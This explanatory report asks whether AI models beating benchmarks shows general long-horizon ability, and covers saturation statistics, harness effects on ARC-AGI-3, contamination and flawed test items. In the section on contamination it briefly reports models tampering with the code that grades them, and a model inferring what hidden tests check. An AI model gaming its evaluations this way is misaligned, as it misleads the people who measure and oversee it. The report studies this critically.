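# Does the Record of Beaten AI Benchmarks Point to General Long-Horizon Capability?

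## What does the argument from beaten benchmarks claim, and what is the objection?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be chess positions, faults in a computer program, questions from a bar exam or problems in research mathematics. AI systems have beaten one benchmark after another. Some forecasters read this record as a trend toward systems that can carry out long and varied projects on their own, including scientific research. Critics answer that success on bounded tasks shows little about whether a system can plan over months or replace scientists.

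A "beaten" benchmark can be one on which a system has outscored human experts, or one that is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and lie near the highest level that any model has shown to be attainable. This definition doesn't depend on human scores, so a benchmark on which two models both outscore human experts is still useful if one model is plainly better than the other. Top models can also have similar scores that are low, which the paper calls stagnation.

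The study measures how tightly the leading models bunch by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would tend to produce. The saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the result of that division. It is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for scores that stand well apart. On a test of 400 questions, scores of 95% and 92% give an index of about 0.86, and scores of 95% and 70% give less than 0.01. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. That count depends on replacing each test's size with its square root before computing the error, so that 400 questions count as 20. Without that step, the index for 95% against 92% drops to about 0.05. When the study tried leaving the step out on its own data, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but fewer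 than one benchmark in five stayed in the same one of the study's five bands.

Akhtar and colleagues allow that saturation may mean models have mastered the task, if the benchmark was a valid measure of it. It may also mean only that the test is too coarse to measure the remaining differences.

How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can do. Narrow ability is competence in one kind of task, while general ability carries over to many kinds, including unfamiliar ones. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser compares pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with general ability at roughly human level, though Musser describes how far the term's meaning has slipped.

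Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that take a sequence of actions with tools, such as running code, to reach a goal. An agent's model runs in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness.

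A long-horizon task takes a skilled person many hours, days or longer, and its later steps depend on earlier ones. (The survey counts sequential decisions instead of hours.) People often confuse this property of the task with two properties of the AI system: how much text the model can take in at once, called its context window, and whether the system retains information between sessions. A harness can help a model with a small context window complete a long task by summarising as it goes. Even with a very large context window, a model may retain nothing from earlier sessions.

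Two chemistry tasks show how far the argument has to generalize. A graduate-level exam question might give the starting materials and conditions of a reaction and ask for the main product. Answering it takes minutes, everything relevant is on the page or in a textbook, and whoever wrote the question already knows the answer. Suppose a chemist instead plans to spend eight months looking for a cheaper catalyst for the same reaction. She has to decide which families of compounds to try, and nobody can tell her in the second week whether she chose well. A contaminated batch in March spoils a comparison she makes in June. At some point the results are mediocre, and she must decide whether to continue. Many steps in her project resemble the exam question, so a forecaster may see the project as a long series of such questions. A critic will say that most of the difficulty lies in the parts of the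 project that the exam question leaves out.

### The four premises

Forecasters do not always spell the argument out, but to get from exam questions to the chemist's project they need something like all of the following:

1. AI systems keep beating new benchmarks, including hard ones.
2. Higher scores reflect real ability, and one shared ability rather than a separate trick for each test.
3. That ability extends from short tasks to long ones.
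4. The tasks in tests resemble real work, including research.

A critic needs to undermine only one of these to leave the conclusion unsupported. That would not show that the conclusion is false, because a machine might still come to run long projects in some way that the benchmark record does not reveal.

The claim that AI models keep beating new tests is about dated scores and is the easiest to check. A benchmark that stayed hard for years would count against it. So would signs that the record looks unbroken only because developers stopped reporting tests on which their models made no progress.

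The objection is that an AI's benchmark scores may not reflect its ability. When a person passes the bar exam, we infer that they can do much that the exam didn't test, because people who can pass it can usually learn to do those other things. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that the exam measures something real in humans, but that in an AI it measures only performance on the exam. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, is more cautious in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*: "It's really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about." The Science News article gives the example of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while it developed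 the model. The natural way to check such a result is to test the model on new questions that no developer has seen.

If the gains come from a shared ability, models that do well on one test should also do well on unrelated ones, and training in one field should improve results in others. If they come from separate tricks, progress should be mostly limited to the areas where developers put their effort.

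Success rates on tasks of increasing length are the evidence to look for when judging whether success on short tasks extends to long ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The reasons models fail also matter. Random slips might become less common as models get more reliable, but a bad plan carried out correctly would be a different kind of problem.

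To make tests resemble real work, researchers can give agents jobs that someone once paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses whole freelance projects. It argues that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably have many of the general cognitive skills of humans, and so could take on new jobs as they arise. But it leaves out projects that require dealing with the client, and it concedes that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work it excludes. In research, the comparable evidence would be findings that specialists accept and build on, from projects in which the system came up with the question itself.

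### What "long-horizon capability" can mean

Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity, since writers use the phrase for at least three abilities.

The simplest is carrying out a long series of known steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this ability by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. These models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. Models that did reason first lasted far longer, and GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps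 in a single turn. For the chemist, the equivalent task is putting several hundred samples through one fixed protocol.

A model could do that perfectly and still plan badly when feedback comes late. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software start-up for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agent sets prices, buys advertising and funds development, but it cannot directly see how satisfied its customers are, and its mistakes show up only later, as cancellations and a worse reputation. Three models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) ended their best runs with more cash than they started with, but none matched a rule-based program that uses no language model.

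*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) reports a similar result from a 90-day simulation of a produce wholesaler. Only three of 16 models earned more than a fixed buying rule. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made an average profit of $7,749 a quarter, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for a scripted expert.

The agents' notes are more informative than the totals. In the simulation, restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in later weeks. In 69 of the 323 quarters with such customers, run with nine of the models, the agent linked the falling orders to its own short deliveries. In only 12 of those 69 did it also extend protection to all six customer accounts within three days of writing that down. After broccoli had run out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra recorded the shortage but kept ordering too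 little, and was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. Bansal and colleagues conclude that noticing a delayed effect, acting on it and improving the outcome are separate achievements. They work for the start-up that built the benchmark, and a simulator can be wrong about how customers behave, but the gap between the agents' notes and their orders does not depend on the simulator's accuracy.

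To hold a whole job, an AI must cover all of its duties as well as work over long periods. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes economic models in which tasks are strict complements, meaning that a firm must complete every required task to produce one unit of output. Under that assumption, an AI that can do nine of the chemist's ten duties produces nothing by itself, even though the tenth may be short, such as persuading a colleague to lend an instrument. In the same models, firms move tasks to machines as the machines improve, so machines could take over a great deal of work before any AI held a whole job.

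### The exchange in *Nature*

In a February 2026 essay in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current large language models already have general intelligence, which they understand as breadth (abilities across many domains) together with depth (strong performance within them). According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they first reject requirements that nobody applies to people: perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind and superhuman skill. Then they weigh evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judge that current models have reached the first two.

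Their best argument is that fairness requires judging machines as we judge other people, whom we credit with intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A pocket calculator fails this standard despite its superhuman arithmetic.

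They also grant that present models do not form goals of their own, but argue that intelligence does not require it. The Oracle of Delphi, as they picture it, gave accurate answers only when someone asked. This limits how much the essay can support a forecast about long projects. A system could meet their standard by answering every question well and still be unable to complete the chemist's eight-month project. If they are right, high scores do reflect a real and general ability, but the claim that it extends to long tasks and real work still needs its own support.

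In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the essay of replacing an older meaning of general intelligence with breadth on tests. The term used to mean flexible competence across a wide range of environments, with robustness under new conditions. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that developers increasingly train on the tests themselves or on material closely resembling them. High scores may therefore come from familiarity and drop when conditions change slightly.

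The critics' deeper point is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, and went on to sort pictures they had never seen. The critics deny that this amounts to abstraction or flexible reasoning. They also cite a study in which language models often matched human ratings of news sources. When the evidence was thin, however, the humans tended to withhold judgement, while the models classified the sources with confidence. Finally, the critics cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years. That figure is a forecast, so it cannot settle what the systems can do.

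In a comment at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin criticized the appeal to fairness. A shopper can normally tell by looking that an apple grew on a tree. Once she learns that many people have been making convincing imitations, looking is no longer enough, and she isn't biased for thinking so. In the same way, he argues, knowing how engineers built a language model rightly changes what its answers are evidence for.

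Part of the dispute is over a word. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that experts reach opposite verdicts on the same systems because some mean performance and others mean reasoning or efficiency. The remaining disagreement is substantive but narrower than the headlines on either side suggest. Eddy Chen and his co-authors claim that high test scores accumulate as evidence of general intelligence, not that they entail it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably score well, but deny that general intelligence can be inferred from high scores. The main question is how likely the present scores would be if the systems lacked general ability. The scores are strong evidence if a system without that ability could hardly perform at expert level in so many fields, but weak evidence, however many there are, if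 training on test-like material could produce them anyway.

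## How quickly have tests in games, coding, exams and science been beaten?

Computers overtook the best human players in chess and Go before the current style of language model testing began. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. Researchers have written a series of tests for language models since 2018, and most of the well-known ones took between six months and three years to beat.

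GLUE and SuperGLUE test understanding of short English texts. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by experts in many fields. In HumanEval, a model writes short functions, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes bugs in real software. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles whose rules the solver must work out.

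The later score in the table is a high score with a known date. It is not always the newest, because developers stop reporting a test once it no longer distinguishes between their models.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | – | – | World champion loses match, May 1997 | – | – |
| Go | – | – | Lee Sedol loses match, March 2016 | – | – |
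| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 88.5 (RoBERTa, July 2019) | 15 months | Yes |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 90 (DeBERTa, January 2021) | 20 months | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | 6 years | No: different hidden puzzles |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 30 months | Yes |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 29% | 92% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | 35 months | Yes |
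| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 88% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 20 months | Roughly |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 81% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 15 months | No: different harness |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | 74% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 22 months | Unclear: tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months | Roughly |
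| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | No: corrected problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | under 6 months | Only the 62.7% |

The FrontierMath figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and is based on a corrected set of 43 problems, whereas the first models were tested on the original 50. SWE-bench Verified also had faults. Akhtar and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working programs.

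Humanity's Last Exam is the only exam in the table that still clearly separates the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to Anthropic's figures in *全球最强 AI 模型*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The report does not specify whether the models could search the web or run code. The models tested when the exam launched could not, so part of the rise in scores since then may come from tools.

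### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The ARC Prize foundation builds its tests around problems that a model cannot answer from memory. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to try actions to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning.

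The score depends on efficiency as well as completion. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. François Chollet, who designed the tests, said in a Semafor report that people can solve all the games, while even the top AI models scored below 1% at launch.

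Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for the same model on the same hidden games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. Anything it worked out but did not write down is lost at the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress the history when a game runs long.

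ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal in the Standard harness, where, oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The most likely explanation is that GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of nearly every game but loses points in the Standard harness mainly by failing to keep track of what it has worked out. The adapter was also cheaper and faster. On the combinations of game and setting that the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads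 and writes.

The Standard score is the right one for ranking different companies' models and for measuring progress since March, because the models should play under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is more defensible for comparing models with people, since human players don't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it leans toward the stricter Standard score and expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness.

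Many early reports compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history.

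A rise from under 1% to 62.7% is still very fast. With the adapter and the maximum setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize, which made the test, had thought that an AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that most real situations lack.

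### What happened across 60 benchmarks

A table of famous tests can mislead if the tests became famous because models beat them. Akhtar and colleagues took a wider sample, collecting 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and reasonably current results. They then added a few heavily cited tests and some to fill gaps, for a total of 60.

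The study's saturation index, $\exp(-R^2)$, reflects only how tightly the top scores bunch, not how high they are. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model, o3, scored 99.2%, and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. The study uses the square root of the number of problems, here about 22.4, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.992 \times 0.008 + 0.982 \times 0.018}{22.4}} \approx 0.034.$$

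Dividing the gap of 0.010 by this gives $R \approx 0.30$ and an index of about 0.92. If all 500 problems counted in full, $R$ would be about 1.4 and the index only 0.14. Even then, the gap would be less than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. So a test can have a low index and still fail to separate the leading models.

Of the 29 benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more, 14 reached 0.9. A high index does not necessarily mean that models have mastered a test. On LiveBench, where the questions are regularly replaced, the five best models scored within about one point of each other, giving an index of 0.99. But they scored only around 79%, so a better model could still score well above them.

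The study also looked for features that protect a test from saturation. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, even though developers cannot train on their hidden questions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit from hiding questions. It also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice tests and tests with free answers. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated, partly because they can detect smaller differences.

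Age made less difference to saturation than people usually assume. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the rise was not statistically significant. In an analysis of all the features together, however, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Some old tests may also be more saturated than they appear, because nobody has run the newest models on them.

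Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, which had remained unsaturated for years when Akhtar and colleagues collected their scores. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 have since reached 98%, so such examples can go out of date quickly.

### Which tests still hold out?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, thinks one familiar kind of test is obsolete. Its article *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes this kind of test as a plain-text problem that an expert could solve within hours, that was easy to mark, and on which experts still beat machines. Its standard example is GPQA, which is now saturated. The article recommends giving up at least one of these properties to make a hard test today.

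Benchmarks that aren't limited to plain text can include visual and spatial tests. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave AI models the assembly manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch did not carefully compare the models with people, but the staff's own attempts suggested a person could finish in well under half an hour.

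That was in May 2026, and scores on other visual tests have risen since. IT之家 reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67% on VIALS-AA, a test of reasoning about scientific images. On RoboDojo, which has a model control a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Both scores leave room for improvement, but a 37-point gain between versions does not suggest a lasting barrier.

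Epoch and METR built MirrorCode to test models on longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it has the documentation and can run the original any number of times. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said on an Epoch AI podcast that he meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it. When the podcast was recorded, models could not finish the hardest programs, which had roughly 100,000 lines of code, though he suspected that a larger computing budget might be enough.

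Models do worse when a job is less precisely specified and they have to finish it through ordinary software. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in the Hindustan Times report, 53.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The model spent about 40 minutes on each task.

Scores also depend on how strictly a test is marked. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and spreadsheet analysis, according to the company's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score over the five attempts would be at least as high and probably higher. Other tests give partial credit, so a model can score well on them without finishing many of the tasks. An employer who needs a finished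 spreadsheet would care more about the strict score.

Tests without easy marking rely on human judges. Epoch cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. It suggests doing the same with conference prizes and law reviews, where experts already judge one another's work. Such tests are slow and expensive to run, and few exist so far, so the lack of beaten tests of this kind is weak evidence that models would fail them.

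The remaining option is to set problems that no human has solved. FrontierMath: Open Problems collects unsolved mathematics questions for which a program can check a proposed solution. Models cannot have memorised the answers, because none exist, and mathematicians can keep adding questions. Models have begun to solve such problems. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims solutions to two open problems in black hole physics. Even so, a collection of open problems remains useful as long as some of them are unsolved.

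### Are benchmark lifetimes getting shorter?

The host of the Epoch podcast shares a common view that most benchmarks now last months, and really good ones a year or two. The evidence in the table is mixed. GLUE lasted only 15 months in 2018 and 2019, about half as long as the later MMLU. Each new ARC-AGI test did last less time than the one before, from six years to 11 months to less than six months, but three tests from one foundation are a small sample.

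The starting scores also differ. The best model at GLUE's launch scored about 70, while models began near zero on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Rising from near zero to a nearly perfect score in 14 months is probably a bigger change than GLUE's rise from 70 to 88.5, although points on different tests aren't directly comparable.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, suggests in the podcast that models beat tests in waves. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered many of the easier language tasks. Reasoning models then beat a set of mathematics tests, and more recently coding agents began to work reliably. ARC-AGI-1 fits this account. Language models made little progress on it until late 2024, when an early version of o3, one of the first reasoning models, reached 76%. If Burnham is right, how long a test lasts depends heavily on how soon the next wave follows its release.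 GPQA is a partial exception, since it came out before reasoning models but, in his view, saturated only in the winter of 2025.

The wider sample cannot settle this either, because Akhtar and colleagues recorded how saturated each benchmark was at one point in time, and calculating a lifetime requires the date it became saturated. Although 43% of the young benchmarks were already highly saturated, this may not indicate rapid turnover. Several recent entries in the sample are revisions or translations of older tests, such as MMLU-Redux and a version of the school mathematics test GSM8K in Indian languages. Models were good at much of this material before the new versions existed.

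A test had to appear in five developers' reports to enter the study's main sample, and developers have little reason to keep publishing a score that never improves. The study also left out tests with images, where Epoch thinks AI lags. Both choices could make benchmarks in general look easier to beat than they are. But developers also drop tests that all their models pass, which could bias the sample in the other direction.

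There is strong evidence that AI systems keep beating new and hard benchmarks made of text problems with answers that are quick to check, including problems that experts wrote specifically to last. This can be true even if benchmarks are not being beaten faster than before. For work that needs vision, many steps in ordinary software or a human judge, the record is shorter and scores are lower, though many are rising quickly.

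## Does a higher score mean that the ability behind it has grown?

A model's score can rise because the model is better, because it has seen the questions, or because someone has changed them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The record of beaten benchmarks supports a forecast only to the extent that the tests have construct validity. The tests' known faults are large, though some have made models look worse than they are.

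### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before a programmer fixed the bug, and its repair must pass hidden tests. The bug reports and the programmers' fixes are online, and AI developers train models on such material.

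OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed the problem. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which later version of the software introduced the setting, followed by the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

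OpenAI next used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every task. GPT-5 was given the human fix and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were memorised or estimate how many points they add. A model that has memorised a fix might also have been able to write it without having seen it.

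Contamination also comes in degrees, as the mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) builds on his account. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Toward the other, it recombines known results, which can amount to real research. This is similar to a chemist recognising a reaction as a variant of one in her textbook, which isn't considered cheating.

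Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test without including any of its questions. The model may learn habits that raise its score, such as guessing what hidden tests will check, without getting much better at repairing software. Nguyen quotes a critic who blames "endless benchmark targeting" for models with a lot of capability but little intelligence. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of training, or stop a model from cheating on the scoring rule, such as by tampering with the code that marks its work, as METR has seen models do in its own tests.

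### Faulty questions

The same audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

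These faults lower scores. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The fault rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, since models would usually pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken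 (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This time, some faults could raise scores and others could lower them. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

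However, lax tests cannot account for all the passes on broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means a model passed about 587 tasks. If only 482 tasks are sound, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones, which is 36 more than the number with lax tests. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it from training. Some of these tasks may also have been passable despite their faults.

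FrontierMath's questions come from expert mathematicians, but many of the questions also had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the total rose to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

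Humanity's Last Exam has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, 16 of which had official answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), reviewers confirmed 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions as correct and repaired another 1,143. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average with the revised questions. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points. The original exam therefore understated what the models could do.

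### Questions that earlier models failed

How the exam's makers chose questions may help explain why so many were faulty. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), contributors were to submit a question with an exact answer only if every model in a preliminary check got it wrong. The check used four models for questions with images and six for text-only questions. A multiple-choice question was still allowed if one model got it right, since that could be a lucky guess.

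A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter easily, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong official answers and that a model solves 80% of the other 950. The model is marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions and on 190 sound ones. The filter keeps these 240 questions, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

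The filter distorts scores even when every question is sound. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions on any attempt. It solves about 200, and the test's makers keep only the 800 it failed, so its score on the finished test is 0%. If they run the same model again, it will solve about 160 of the 800, and its score will rise to about 20% even though its ability has not changed.

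Questions usually differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If the model's chance on question $i$ is $p_i$, its expected score on the second run is

$$\frac{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum (1-p_i)}.$$

Each question counts in proportion to $1-p_i$, the chance that the model failed it the first time. If every $p_i$ is 0.2, the expected score on a second run is 20%. If the model has no chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, it still averages 20% on the full set, but its expected second score on the questions it failed is 15%. This expected second score cannot exceed the average on the full set. Filtering with several models lowers it further. If six models have these same chances and must all fail a question for it to be included, the expected score on a second run is about 2%.

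*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that went through three rounds of training on programs it had proposed itself. The first round seemed to improve its results on an exam whose questions were chosen according to what the untrained model could answer. On a fresh exam of 2,340 items, chosen without regard to the model's answers, the score rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Success on the items the untrained model had missed rose by 3.8 percentage points, while success on those it had solved fell by 37.1 points. An exam of only the missed items would have shown progress when there was almost none. The later rounds did bring a real gain, raising the score on the fresh exam to 16.7%.

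The rebound from zero explains none of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam from under 10% to 74%, because the launch scores already included it. Those scores came from running models on the finished exam, after the filter had been applied, and the exam's paper attributes some of the low accuracy to randomness and lucky guesses.

Later models could still have an advantage, because they were not used to filter the questions and may not share the weaknesses of the models that were. *ARCH-B* (2026) screened questions with four models and then tested others, which averaged 28.65% on the questions that all four had failed. That average covers only 33 questions, and some of the other models may simply have been stronger. Even if the effect were as large on Humanity's Last Exam, it would raise the score of a model of unchanged ability to about 29%, and about 45 points of the rise would still be unexplained.

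### Do new benchmarks expose gains specific to old ones?

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, argue that higher scores often reflect improvement on a particular benchmark rather than in the kind of reasoning it is meant to test. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25 benchmarks, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. They say that once models master a test, a harder one replaces it and scores drop. In their view, models that had mastered mathematical reasoning, for example, should not score so much lower on a new mathematics test.

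But people who write new benchmarks deliberately make them harder and often remove questions that current models can solve, so scores would drop even if every earlier gain were real. Deveci and Ataman acknowledge that greater difficulty could explain lower scores just as well as contamination. They also found that when a model improves on one benchmark, it generally improves on others of the same reasoning type, which is hard to explain if gains are confined to single tests.

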